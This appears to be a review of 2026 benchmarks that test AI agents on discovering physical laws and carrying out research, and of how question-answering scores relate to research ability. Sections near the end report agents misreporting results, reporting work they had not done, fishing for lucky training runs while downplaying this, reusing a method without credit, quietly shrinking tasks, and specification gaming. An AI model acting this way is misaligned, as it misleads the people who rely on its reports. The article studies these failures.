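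which has four unknowns, so four experiments are enough. The agent runs one experiment with any values and then doubles each input in turn. If doubling the distance multiplies the force by 0.354, then c is log₂ 0.354, or −1.5. Many of the harder laws aren't simple products of powers and need more work.

Noise makes this kind of calculation less reliable. Zheng and colleagues found that even a noise level of 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%. More noise reduced it further, although the formulas it submitted still fitted the data about as well. The agent was apparently finding formulas that were close to the truth but had the wrong form. NewtonBench's main results use exact data, so they probably overstate how well the same models would do with real instruments.

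Access to Python helped weak models and hurt some strong ones. GPT-4.1's score rose from 6% to 19%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 51% to 41%. GPT-5 lost less than three points, which could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models used code to refine their first idea instead of looking for a better one, though they stress that their evidence is only correlational.

For example, in two of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs, the hidden law was that heat equals m · ΔT · c^2.5, where m is mass, ΔT the change in temperature and c the heat capacity. In the run without Python, the model noticed that doubling c multiplied the heat by about 5.7, calculated that log₂ 5.7 is about 2.5, and found the law. In the run with Python, it tested ΔT², then c², and neither fit. It then ran out of turns and submitted the textbook formula, m · c · ΔT, which its data had already ruled out.

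In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) tried to get the same results from fewer experiments. Their program first varies one input at a time and fits a product of powers. A language model then proposes formulas, the program picks further experiments, and the model writes the final law in a fresh conversation. On medium-difficulty tasks, GPT-4.1 with Python used an average of 8.9 measurements this way, compared with 43 when it worked freely. Its average numerical error fell from 0.63 to 0.15. It found the right formula in 43% of runs instead of 38%, a difference well within chance.

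The saving came partly from the rules, which let the program request only four measurements at a time but enforced no limit on the free agent. Selecting experiments carefully did little to help find the formula. Choosing the experiments on which the candidate formulas disagreed most led to 10 correct laws in 24 runs, and choosing at random led to 11. The choice of later experiments may not matter much when the data are exact and the first few experiments already vary each input separately.

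### PhysGym

Chen and colleagues handled recall differently. Their 97 problems use real physics, but the agent gets one of four levels of information. At level 1, it gets the full problem description and the meaning of each variable. Level 2 removes the description, level 3 also removes the meanings, and level 4 also replaces names such as m and v with var_1 and var_2. At every level, the agent can run up to 100 experiments by setting the variables and reading the result.

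| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |

The same experiments are available at all four levels, so more than half of the first two models' level 1 successes depended on the written description. With the full description, a model can often derive the equation from known physics and use experiments only to check it. In successful runs, o4-mini averaged 7 experiments at level 1 and 20 at level 4. It ran more experiments to compensate for the missing information, but never came close to using the 100 available. On problems with ten or more variables, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini succeeded only at level 1.

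A model sometimes solved a problem at level 3 or 4 but failed it at level 1 or 2, where it had more information. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models use prior knowledge inconsistently, though ordinary variation between runs could also produce some of these reversals.

At level 4, where variable names are hidden, an agent can't use its knowledge of physics to decide which variables are likely to matter, although it may still recognise a familiar formula from the data. When the law is altered instead, the agent knows what the variables mean but can't rely on the formula it remembers. Real research on a new phenomenon is probably closer to this second case. Unlike a laboratory, PhysGym also lets the agent have a hypothesis checked against the true equation before it finishes.

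### DiscoverPhysics

DiscoverPhysics changes more than the exponent in a physical law. Some of its worlds contain invisible particles, several species that interact in different ways, or forces that change over time. Wiemann and colleagues built 22 worlds and keep 11 of them private. They argue that working out which variables matter is a large part of discovery, and that tests such as NewtonBench give the agent those variables. Agents in DiscoverPhysics receive no hint about the force law or about whether hidden particles exist.

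To pass a world, the agent must submit a program that predicts the paths of new particles with a normalised error below 10%, and it must explain the physics in words. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation against an expert's rubric, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 passed 22%. No other model passed more than 5%. With five attempts per world, Opus passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once and GPT-5.5 passed 8. Opus passed about half of its attempts on those 11 worlds and none on the rest. If it had the same 26% chance on every world, it would be expected to pass about 17 at least once, so more attempts would probably help less than the first five did. The worlds that the best models failed tended to have hidden structure, such as unseen particles or an extra dimension.

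An agent can make accurate predictions from a wrong explanation. For example, if an invisible mass lies to the left of all the test particles, an agent that describes its pull as a steady wind from the right may still predict accurately how nearby particles move. GPT-5.5's prediction error was about a fifth of Opus's, but its explanations scored no better, at 0.59 compared with 0.61. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

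The other tests each rely mainly on one kind of evidence. NewtonBench mostly checks the formula. MAD Physics scores predictions, because an agent's budget allows only a few readings and several formulas can fit them equally well. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) also scores predictions, for experimental conditions the agent has not seen. Requiring both a prediction and an explanation is stricter, but it makes the result depend on another model's judgement. The model that judged Opus 4.7's explanations came from the same family, though it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher when the agents had eight rounds of experiments or fewer.

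### Keeping a hypothesis that the data contradict

In MAD Physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected a law that fitted its data, and in NewtonBench it submitted one that didn't. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such failures are in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer but small model. On NewtonBench, it most often failed by making claims that its data didn't support, for example by misreading or inventing a result. On a test about enzyme reactions, it more often failed by considering too narrow a range of hypotheses. In about a quarter of the failures on each test, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

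Yu and colleagues then built a harness called EpiCompass to prevent this. It keeps a record of every hypothesis, with the experiments for and against it, and reruns each hypothesis on all the data so far. To propose a new hypothesis, the agent must draft four and choose one. It must also review the whole record before submitting an answer.

With the same limits on experiments, EpiCompass did better than the strongest of three alternatives on all three tests and with all three models that Yu and colleagues tried. Its largest relative gain in accuracy on NewtonBench was 19.9%, which would take a model from 50% to about 60%. One of the alternatives also drafted four hypotheses at a time, so the extra drafts alone don't explain the improvement. But EpiCompass uses more computation, which may explain some of the gain.

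The Strategy prompt in MAD Physics and Mandve and Fernando's planner also improved results without changing the model. The models could evidently follow a more careful procedure than the one they chose themselves, as the models in *Causal Discovery Bench* could once they had written instructions. Stronger models may need less of this help. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and Opus 4.7 did much better than earlier Claude models on DiscoverPhysics, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had passed fewer than 2% of its attempts.

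## How do agents do when the task is closer to real research?

Finding a hidden force law is only one part of research. Several tests from 2026 cover more of the work, from running a laboratory's data analysis to writing a complete paper. They differ mainly in how much the agent has to decide for itself. Their scores aren't directly comparable, but the best agents now complete most tasks that a scientist has fully specified and still fail nearly all tasks that start from an open question.

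### Running a scientist's workflow

The agent has the least to decide in Terminal-Bench-Science. Its 70 tasks come from researchers' own work and include reconstructing images, calibrating sensors and fitting models. Terminal-Bench, the group behind it, wanted to test whole computational workflows because existing science benchmarks mostly tested textbook knowledge or isolated skills. The agent types commands into a terminal and hands in files such as an analysis, a simulation or a proof. Software then runs tests written for that task. The agent has to pass all of them, so it gets no credit for a good analysis with one wrong output.

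Terminal-Bench received 920 proposals, approved 464 and ended up with 70 tasks. Reviewers rejected tasks that the leading agents could already solve easily, and they used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to set the difficulty. At launch in August 2026, Opus 5 passed 30% of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol 22% and Claude Fable 5 21%. As with HLE, these scores were low partly because the tasks were selected to be hard for leading models.

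Those scores were soon out of date. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, at 68% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63%. In October, Artificial Analysis measured 63% and 59% for the same two models, and 58% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34%, and most open-weight models scored under 10%.

The small gaps between scores don't mean much. Snorkel AI gives Astra's score an error of 3.2 points, calculated by treating three runs of each task as 210 independent attempts. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real error is probably larger, up to 5.6 points. The rise from 30% to 68% is far too big for this error to explain, even allowing for how the makers chose the tasks.

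The goal of Terminal-Bench is for agents to do the time-consuming technical work so that scientists can concentrate on defining questions, forming hypotheses and interpreting results. A high score is evidence that an agent can carry out a plan that somebody else has made.

### Questions that the data can't answer

*InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, April 2026) tests agents on questions about made-up folders of research data. The agents must also decide whether the data are sufficient to answer each question. A program picks a scientific field at random, has a small language model invent a project with variables and relationships between them, and fills the folders with tables. The program records how it made the data, so it can work out the right answer to each question or determine that the data can't answer it.

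One question about a fermentation experiment asks for the median amount of glucose. The agent has to find the files with the right date, file number and acidity, then keep only the rows with the right temperature and amount of biomass. If no rows match, the agent should say that the question has no answer. Other questions have no answer because a variable is missing, there are too few data, or an unmeasured factor could explain the result.

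GPT-5.4 got 49% of 500 questions right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 44%, while three smaller models scored between 24% and 30%. Many models answered confidently when the data were insufficient. Accuracy rose with the number of tool calls but not reliably with the number of tokens, because stronger agents often wrote a program to analyse a large file instead of reading it.

Bentham and Srikumar also had other language models reword the questions to sound more natural. Opus 4.6's score fell to between 28% and 42%, depending on which model did the rewording. Some of that drop occurred because the rewording changed what was being asked. In the fermentation question, "one of 4.0, 5.0, or 6.0" became acidity that "ranged from 4.0 to 6.0", which would also include a file at 4.5. The scores on the original wording are a better guide, though they come from models that are now several releases old.

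### A simulator that leaves something out

An agent can have plenty of data and still have the wrong model of the world. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests this with a standard laboratory problem. The agent has to find out how easily heat flows through a plate, how much heat the plate stores and how quickly it loses heat to the air. It gets the readings from one heating experiment, designs up to four more, and fits a simulator to the results. In many tasks, the simulator leaves out something that affects the real plate, such as a glued joint or heat radiating from the front.

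A joint slows the flow of heat, much as a lower conductivity would. The simulator can therefore match the readings almost perfectly with the wrong conductivity, which is 12% too low in one example. A pattern in the small remaining errors is the clue that the conductivity is wrong.

For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. Weston and colleagues score the range by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, both on a logarithmic scale. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, while a range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. The table covers the 38 tasks in which the simulator lacks real physics and the agent has no correct alternative to choose.

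| Model | Ranges that contain the truth | Score at default settings (lower is better) | Best score at any setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 | 0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 | 0.097 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.35 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 1.39 | 1.33 |

Fable 5.2 and Astra did well mainly because they designed experiments in which the missing physics hardly matters, for example by heating the plate gently. Identifying the missing effect helped less than one might expect. Opus 5.5 named it in 35% of these runs, and when it did, only 77% of its ranges contained the true value, compared with 82% of Astra's in the runs where Astra never identified the effect.

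Telling models to report wider ranges didn't help. Explaining the strategy improved their scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but barely changed how often the ranges were right. With a high reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 roughly matched Astra's default result, and the Claude 5.5 models needed 13 to 31 times as much reasoning for gains of this kind. They seem to have the ability but don't use it by default.

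The agents also had to predict a measurement they couldn't make. In every run with missing physics, the correct value fell within the range stated by Astra and by each of the current Claude models. Opus 5.5 could therefore be badly wrong about the plate and still predict its temperature.

### Predicting without explaining

*EurekaBench* by Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tests predictions and explanations separately. Its 26 problems come from six fields, including neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics, and human scientists have only partly solved them. The agent gets a puzzling observation, a simulator for running experiments, a powerful graphics chip, four hours and up to 1,000 steps. It submits a written explanation and a program that makes predictions from that explanation. In one problem, the agent has to find a law for how an Antarctic ice shelf flows.

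Two language models check whether the explanation respects basic facts of the field. Software runs the program on new data to measure its accuracy. The two models then check the explanation against a list of insights that a perfect one would provide, 306 in all. For the ice shelf, one of these is why ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched.

| Agent | Predictive accuracy | Share of insights | Problems where it broke a basic constraint |
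|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |

The best agents predict almost as well as the human scientists' mechanisms do, but they provide far fewer insights. Fable 5.1 and Astra are level on prediction but 13 points apart on insight, so one score is a poor substitute for the other. Geng and colleagues think the agents treated the problems as exercises in fitting data, although they were told in the instructions that insights would count too.

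The comparison with humans is rather unfair to the agents. The list of insights is based partly on what the human scientists had already found, and the human entry is the current state of research on each problem, whereas an agent had four hours. A scientist starting from scratch would surely score well below 69.7% in that time. The agents' constraint violations are harder to excuse, because they involve things a specialist would take for granted.

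### Deciding what to claim

*TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH*, released in September 2026, is the test mentioned earlier that lets the agent choose what to claim. Its 40 tasks come from studies published between 2018 and 2024, mostly in *Nature Communications*. The benchmark hides each study's conclusions, after a check that two of the study's main results can be recovered from the data. A language model grades the agent's claims on 29 points. None of these requires the agent to reach the original study's conclusion, so a well-supported negative result can score just as well.

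Four harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, ran the same model and scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They earned about 35 of the 45 points for evidence that others can trace and check, and 8 or 9 of the 10 for novelty. They earned about 2 of the 15 points for control tests, and 1 or 2 of the 15 for showing that a result survives reasonable changes in the analysis.

If an agent finds that warmer samples give a stronger signal, a control test would check whether the instrument itself reads higher when warm. Agents that can write the main analysis could presumably write this test too, so the step they missed was probably deciding to run it.

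The agents also earned almost none of the 10 points for confirming a claim on a second dataset. That may not be entirely their fault, since the makers required the data to contain repeats, varied conditions or something similar, but did not require a separate dataset. All four harnesses used the same model, so their nearly identical scores are weak evidence about agents in general.

### Carrying out a scientist's next idea

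In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a complete paper. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, contributed 15 ideas for follow-ups to published or forthcoming work, along with the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One idea was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. The agents had the original paper, code and data, could see the conditions from the start, and had no time limit.

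Nine agents produced 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed an honesty check. Ninety papers didn't match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 reported work the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it.

The papers are probably better than the zero makes them look. A paper fails if it misses a single condition, and many conditions concern paperwork, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Astra met 84% of the conditions specific to each idea. Lee and colleagues marked 83 papers as missing the scientists' scientific targets, so the other 52 apparently met them. Astra was also the judge and may have scored its own papers too generously, though none of them passed completely either.

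### Two papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike what it can handle. The answers weren't yet online, so the agents couldn't look them up. The researchers then asked original authors to review the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

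Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional money for computing. The reviewers gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing very hard to follow.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran experiments for hundreds of GPU-hours. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

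The agents then dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that the signals it had been looking for didn't exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, said it was "a huge leap" to go from a few failed attempts to that conclusion.

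Both agents had access to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. It flagged many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims rather than designing a better experiment. They also stopped with more than half of their running budget unused, much as agents did in Gravity-Bench.

A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness had most of the same problems. GPT-5.6 Sol used real data of the kind the question called for, whereas Opus had mostly relied on artificial changes to its data. But it spent its $3,000 in a little over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

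Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) acknowledges that both researchers are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself, which could have influenced the study. Neither bias seems likely to lower an acceptable paper's score to a 1 or a 2, and the AI reviews were also mostly negative.

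### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that uses a measurement instead of reviewers. An agent has to invent a better way to train a language model, and its result is compared with that of SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

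On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what the underlying model could do.

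Both agents inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will average 1.5 points above the true value, even when the method has no effect. Both agents recognised this in their working notes. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol did not mention its own. Anyone relying on such a write-up would have to check the experiments, which removes much of the benefit of delegating them.

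Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they faced an easier test. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the paper. None of these models matched the original result, so they faced obstacles beyond coming up with the idea.

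Epoch AI has also tried the newest models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two newer models still didn't meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

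### Which failures recur

The most widespread failure is accepting a result without running the check that could have shown it to be wrong. Lee and colleagues found this in 58 of the 64 agent runs they read. In one, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a checking program that used the same incomplete list, so the check reported that all 41 runs were finished. The missing control tests in TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH and the confident answers in InfiniteScienceGym look like the same weakness. It appears with different models, tasks and graders, so it probably isn't a product of any one test.

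Agents also have trouble deciding when to change course. Lee and colleagues found that in 34 of the 64 runs, agents recognised a shortfall but wrote it up instead of fixing it, which is close to what happened in the Kirgis trial. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own topics and received 21 to 26 criticisms per run from an AI critic. They adopted most of the criticisms and often improved their measurements, but never changed the question. Fable 5.1 made the opposite mistake when it abandoned SDPO, a method that works. Agents therefore seem to have trouble judging how much a bad result should count, and are not simply stubborn.

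A third habit is making the task smaller without saying so, which agents did in 21 of the 64 runs. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had noticed it with much older models. When training took too long, their coding agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the planned method with a simpler one. Three of their four attempts at a paper failed.

Dishonest reporting varied more across the studies. It was common in *Into the Unknown* and present in Epoch AI's trial, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cases in the final papers. In their trial, helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five. This suggests that instructions and harness matter. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both budgeted poorly, but Opus 4.8 spent too little and GPT-5.6 Sol spent too fast. Overlong papers were a problem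 only in the Kirgis trial, and agents fished for lucky training runs only in Epoch AI's.

### What agents achieved in 2026

Agents have also produced results that experts find useful. In January, an AI method wrote a faster version of a program that AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, depends on. The new version beat the best human one by more than 15%, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026). The engineers who set the problem described the strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". In August, Anthropic reported that agents driven by Claude Opus 4.8 could devise training methods to correct faults such as flattery and deception in other models. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, according to *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026).

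Agents also do well in competitions to train a small model as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 attempts by 18 models at one such competition, and some agents beat the human baseline. The company doubts that the methods would carry over to training real models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar task with images, on which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable found new improvements. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, which Epoch AI also caught Fable 5 doing.

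In all of these cases, the agent could measure its progress easily and often. Discussing the longstanding scientific problems that agents have solved, Geng and colleagues similarly say that agents' search works best when the goal is explicit and the result is easy to verify. When an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep what works, misjudging any single experiment does little harm. In the Kirgis trial, by contrast, the agent had to decide what would count as progress.

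A broad task can still have a fixed measure. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* reports results from FrontierML, in which agents get up to $200 to spend on data and computing for each of 21 machine-learning projects. They choose the design, find the data and rent the hardware. With $200 per project, Claude Opus 5.5 improved the average score by 58.8 points, compared with 66.1 for a human researcher. The gap is much smaller than in any of the trials without a fixed measure.

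Agents can also speed up research that a person directs. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training program run faster using one of two models. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. However, Fable 5 made no progress when Epoch AI asked it to invent a method alone.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and find that these skills are becoming harder to measure. The Kirgis trial used models that are at least one generation old, and neither Epoch AI's training test nor *Into the Unknown* included Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2's results with the faulty simulator give some reason to expect it to show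 better judgement in a longer project, but those runs involved at most four new experiments on a single plate.

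## Do question-answering scores predict how well agents do research?

Question-answering scores partly predict how well agents do research. If one model scores 30 points higher than another on GPQA Diamond or Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), it is probably also the better research agent. The scores are much less useful for choosing between two leading models, and they don't show how much of a research project either one can finish.

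### Models that lead on one test tend to lead on others

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, this means two randomly chosen models will come in the same order on both benchmarks about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for different kinds, so a model's rank carries over fairly well from one field to another.

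Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. This sum accounts for about half of the variation, and GPQA Diamond narrowly has the largest weight in it. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may be artificial, because many models had not taken every test and Epoch AI filled the gaps with scores from similar models.

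One number may capture so much because very different tasks depend on a single underlying ability, in which case a model that gets better at GPQA should also get better at research. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may be training their models on all of them at once. A higher GPQA score would then come with better experiments only if the developer had also trained the model to run experiments. Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern that separates agentic tasks from vision and very hard mathematics, with several Claude models at the agentic end. It considers this slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding.

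In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to predict agents' scores from ordinary questions. They started with 19 benchmarks that are cheap to run, including GPQA. For each of four agentic tests, they picked the 100 items that best predicted 14 models' scores. Three of the tests cover software engineering, and the fourth covers answering questions with web browsing and other tools. To check each prediction, they chose the items using 13 of the models and predicted the score of the one left out. The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average and put 84% of pairs of models in the right order.

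This is impressive for 100 short questions, but the study's design weakens it as evidence for GPQA. Song and colleagues chose the questions for their predictive power, and those chosen for the browsing test came mostly from benchmarks of planning and following instructions. For one text-only coding test, many of the best predictors were visual puzzles, which presumably identify the stronger models without testing the skills that the coding agent uses. Several of the 14 models are also closely related, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the method often had data on a model similar to the one it was predicting. None of the four target tests involves scientific research.

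Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, come closer to testing research itself. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science, including molecular simulation, identifying compounds from spectra and identifying the ions in a solution. They also wrote questions for each area and used the answers to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability. Reasoning ability accounted for 41% of the variation in success that their statistical model could explain, and the choice of harness for only 1.5%. So questions about a task can predict which models will do it well. But the study tested only three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, so almost any measure on which they differ would have predicted a good deal of the variation in success.

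### Choosing between two strong models

The scores Artificial Analysis published in October 2026 for HLE-Diamond (the refined version of HLE) and Terminal-Bench-Science (the test of research workflows) fit this pattern.

| Model | HLE-Diamond | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 63% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 37% | 34% |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.97, but nearly all of it comes from Kimi being far behind on both tests. Someone who used HLE-Diamond to choose between Opus and Astra would have picked the one that scored lower on the research workflows. Opus's four-point lead on HLE-Diamond is about two standard errors, and Astra's four-point lead on Terminal-Bench-Science amounts to about three tasks, so it isn't clear which is better at the workflows.

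A simple model shows why a correlation can be high overall and useless at the top. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus a separate random quirk for that test. The correlation between the two tests is then

r = G² / (G² + Q²)

where G is the typical spread in general ability and Q is the typical size of a quirk. If abilities differ by 20 points and quirks by 5, r is 400/425, or 0.94. Among leading models whose abilities differ by only 3 points, the same quirks give 9/34, or 0.26. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will come in the same order on almost any test.

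Correlations are often lower in other comparisons. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, found a rank correlation of only 0.59 with GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small model, came first on GPQA, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was fifth there and second on AgentVQA. The comparison used only 150 GPQA questions, and the best GPQA scores are so close together that their order is partly luck, which lowers the correlation with any other test. Scores on the spatial-planning part of AgentVQA were much better predictors of scores on an interactive test of a similar skill, with a correlation of 0.895 over 12 models. One test probably predicts another best when both require similar skills.

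*APTBench* (2025) even found mostly negative correlations between scores on general benchmarks, such as MMLU and two mathematics tests, and scores on tests of coding and customer-service agents. The models may have been similar in overall strength, and some developers may have put more work into agents than others. This seems more plausible than the idea that knowing more makes an agent worse.

A model's performance can vary widely between benchmarks. Kimi, for example, scored far below Opus on HLE-Diamond, but in the same set of results it had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, at 67%. A laboratory that ruled Kimi out because of its HLE score would have missed the top model for coding tasks like these.

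*Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 100 tasks using a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led earlier question-answering tests in materials science, but it succeeded in only about half of its attempts here, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. The two models scored nearly the same on tasks that required only the documentation. Claude did no better in a second harness, so the first harness probably didn't cause its low score. The published version, *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, concludes that domain knowledge does not translate into experimental ability. Four models, all now old, are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but Claude's result does show that a model can lead on question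 answering and still trail another at running experiments.

A more basic limit is that GPQA can rank models in the right order for research without showing how well any of them do it. If every model's score on a research test fell by half, the test's correlation with GPQA would stay the same. In the trial where nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers, none of the papers met every condition, a result compatible with any ranking of the agents on GPQA.

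### Fifty steps at 98%

Exam questions are scored separately, but errors add up over a long research task. An agent that gets each of 50 necessary steps right 98% of the time, independently and with no chance to correct errors, finishes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, the difference between 98% and 99% is two questions, too few to distinguish models reliably. In this example, the same difference in accuracy per step raises the number of finished tasks by about two-thirds.

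The assumption that errors are independent matters a good deal. If the agent instead never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and gets 96% of the steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but it now finishes 56% of tasks. Real agents are probably somewhere between these cases, since some projects suit them much better than others.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November, measures how far scores fall when a model has to be right every time. Its 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related ones, set tasks that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when all four prompts in a family had to be right. They scored 100% when one success in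 four was enough, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than inability to do the tasks.

The drop is about what independent errors would produce, since 0.96⁴ is 85% and 0.98⁴ is 92%. The errors therefore don't seem to be confined to a few families that a user could learn to avoid, although 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The test includes only prompts whose original version had caused an error by at least one of five models in four tries, so, as with HLE, the scores are lower than they would be on a fair sample of easy tasks. Each prompt allows only one reply, so the test can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake and recover.

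Noticing mistakes changes the sum a great deal. If an agent makes an error on a share e of its n steps and then finds and repairs a share c of those errors, its chance of finishing is

P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With 50 steps and a 2% error rate per step, repairing half of the errors raises the chance of success from 36% to 61%, and repairing four-fifths raises it to 82%. A mediocre agent that checks its work can therefore outperform a better one that doesn't. But an agent may also throw out a correct result when checking, as Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently did with the inverse-square law. If the agent repairs four-fifths of its errors but spoils 1% of its correct steps, its chance of success falls from 82% to 50%.

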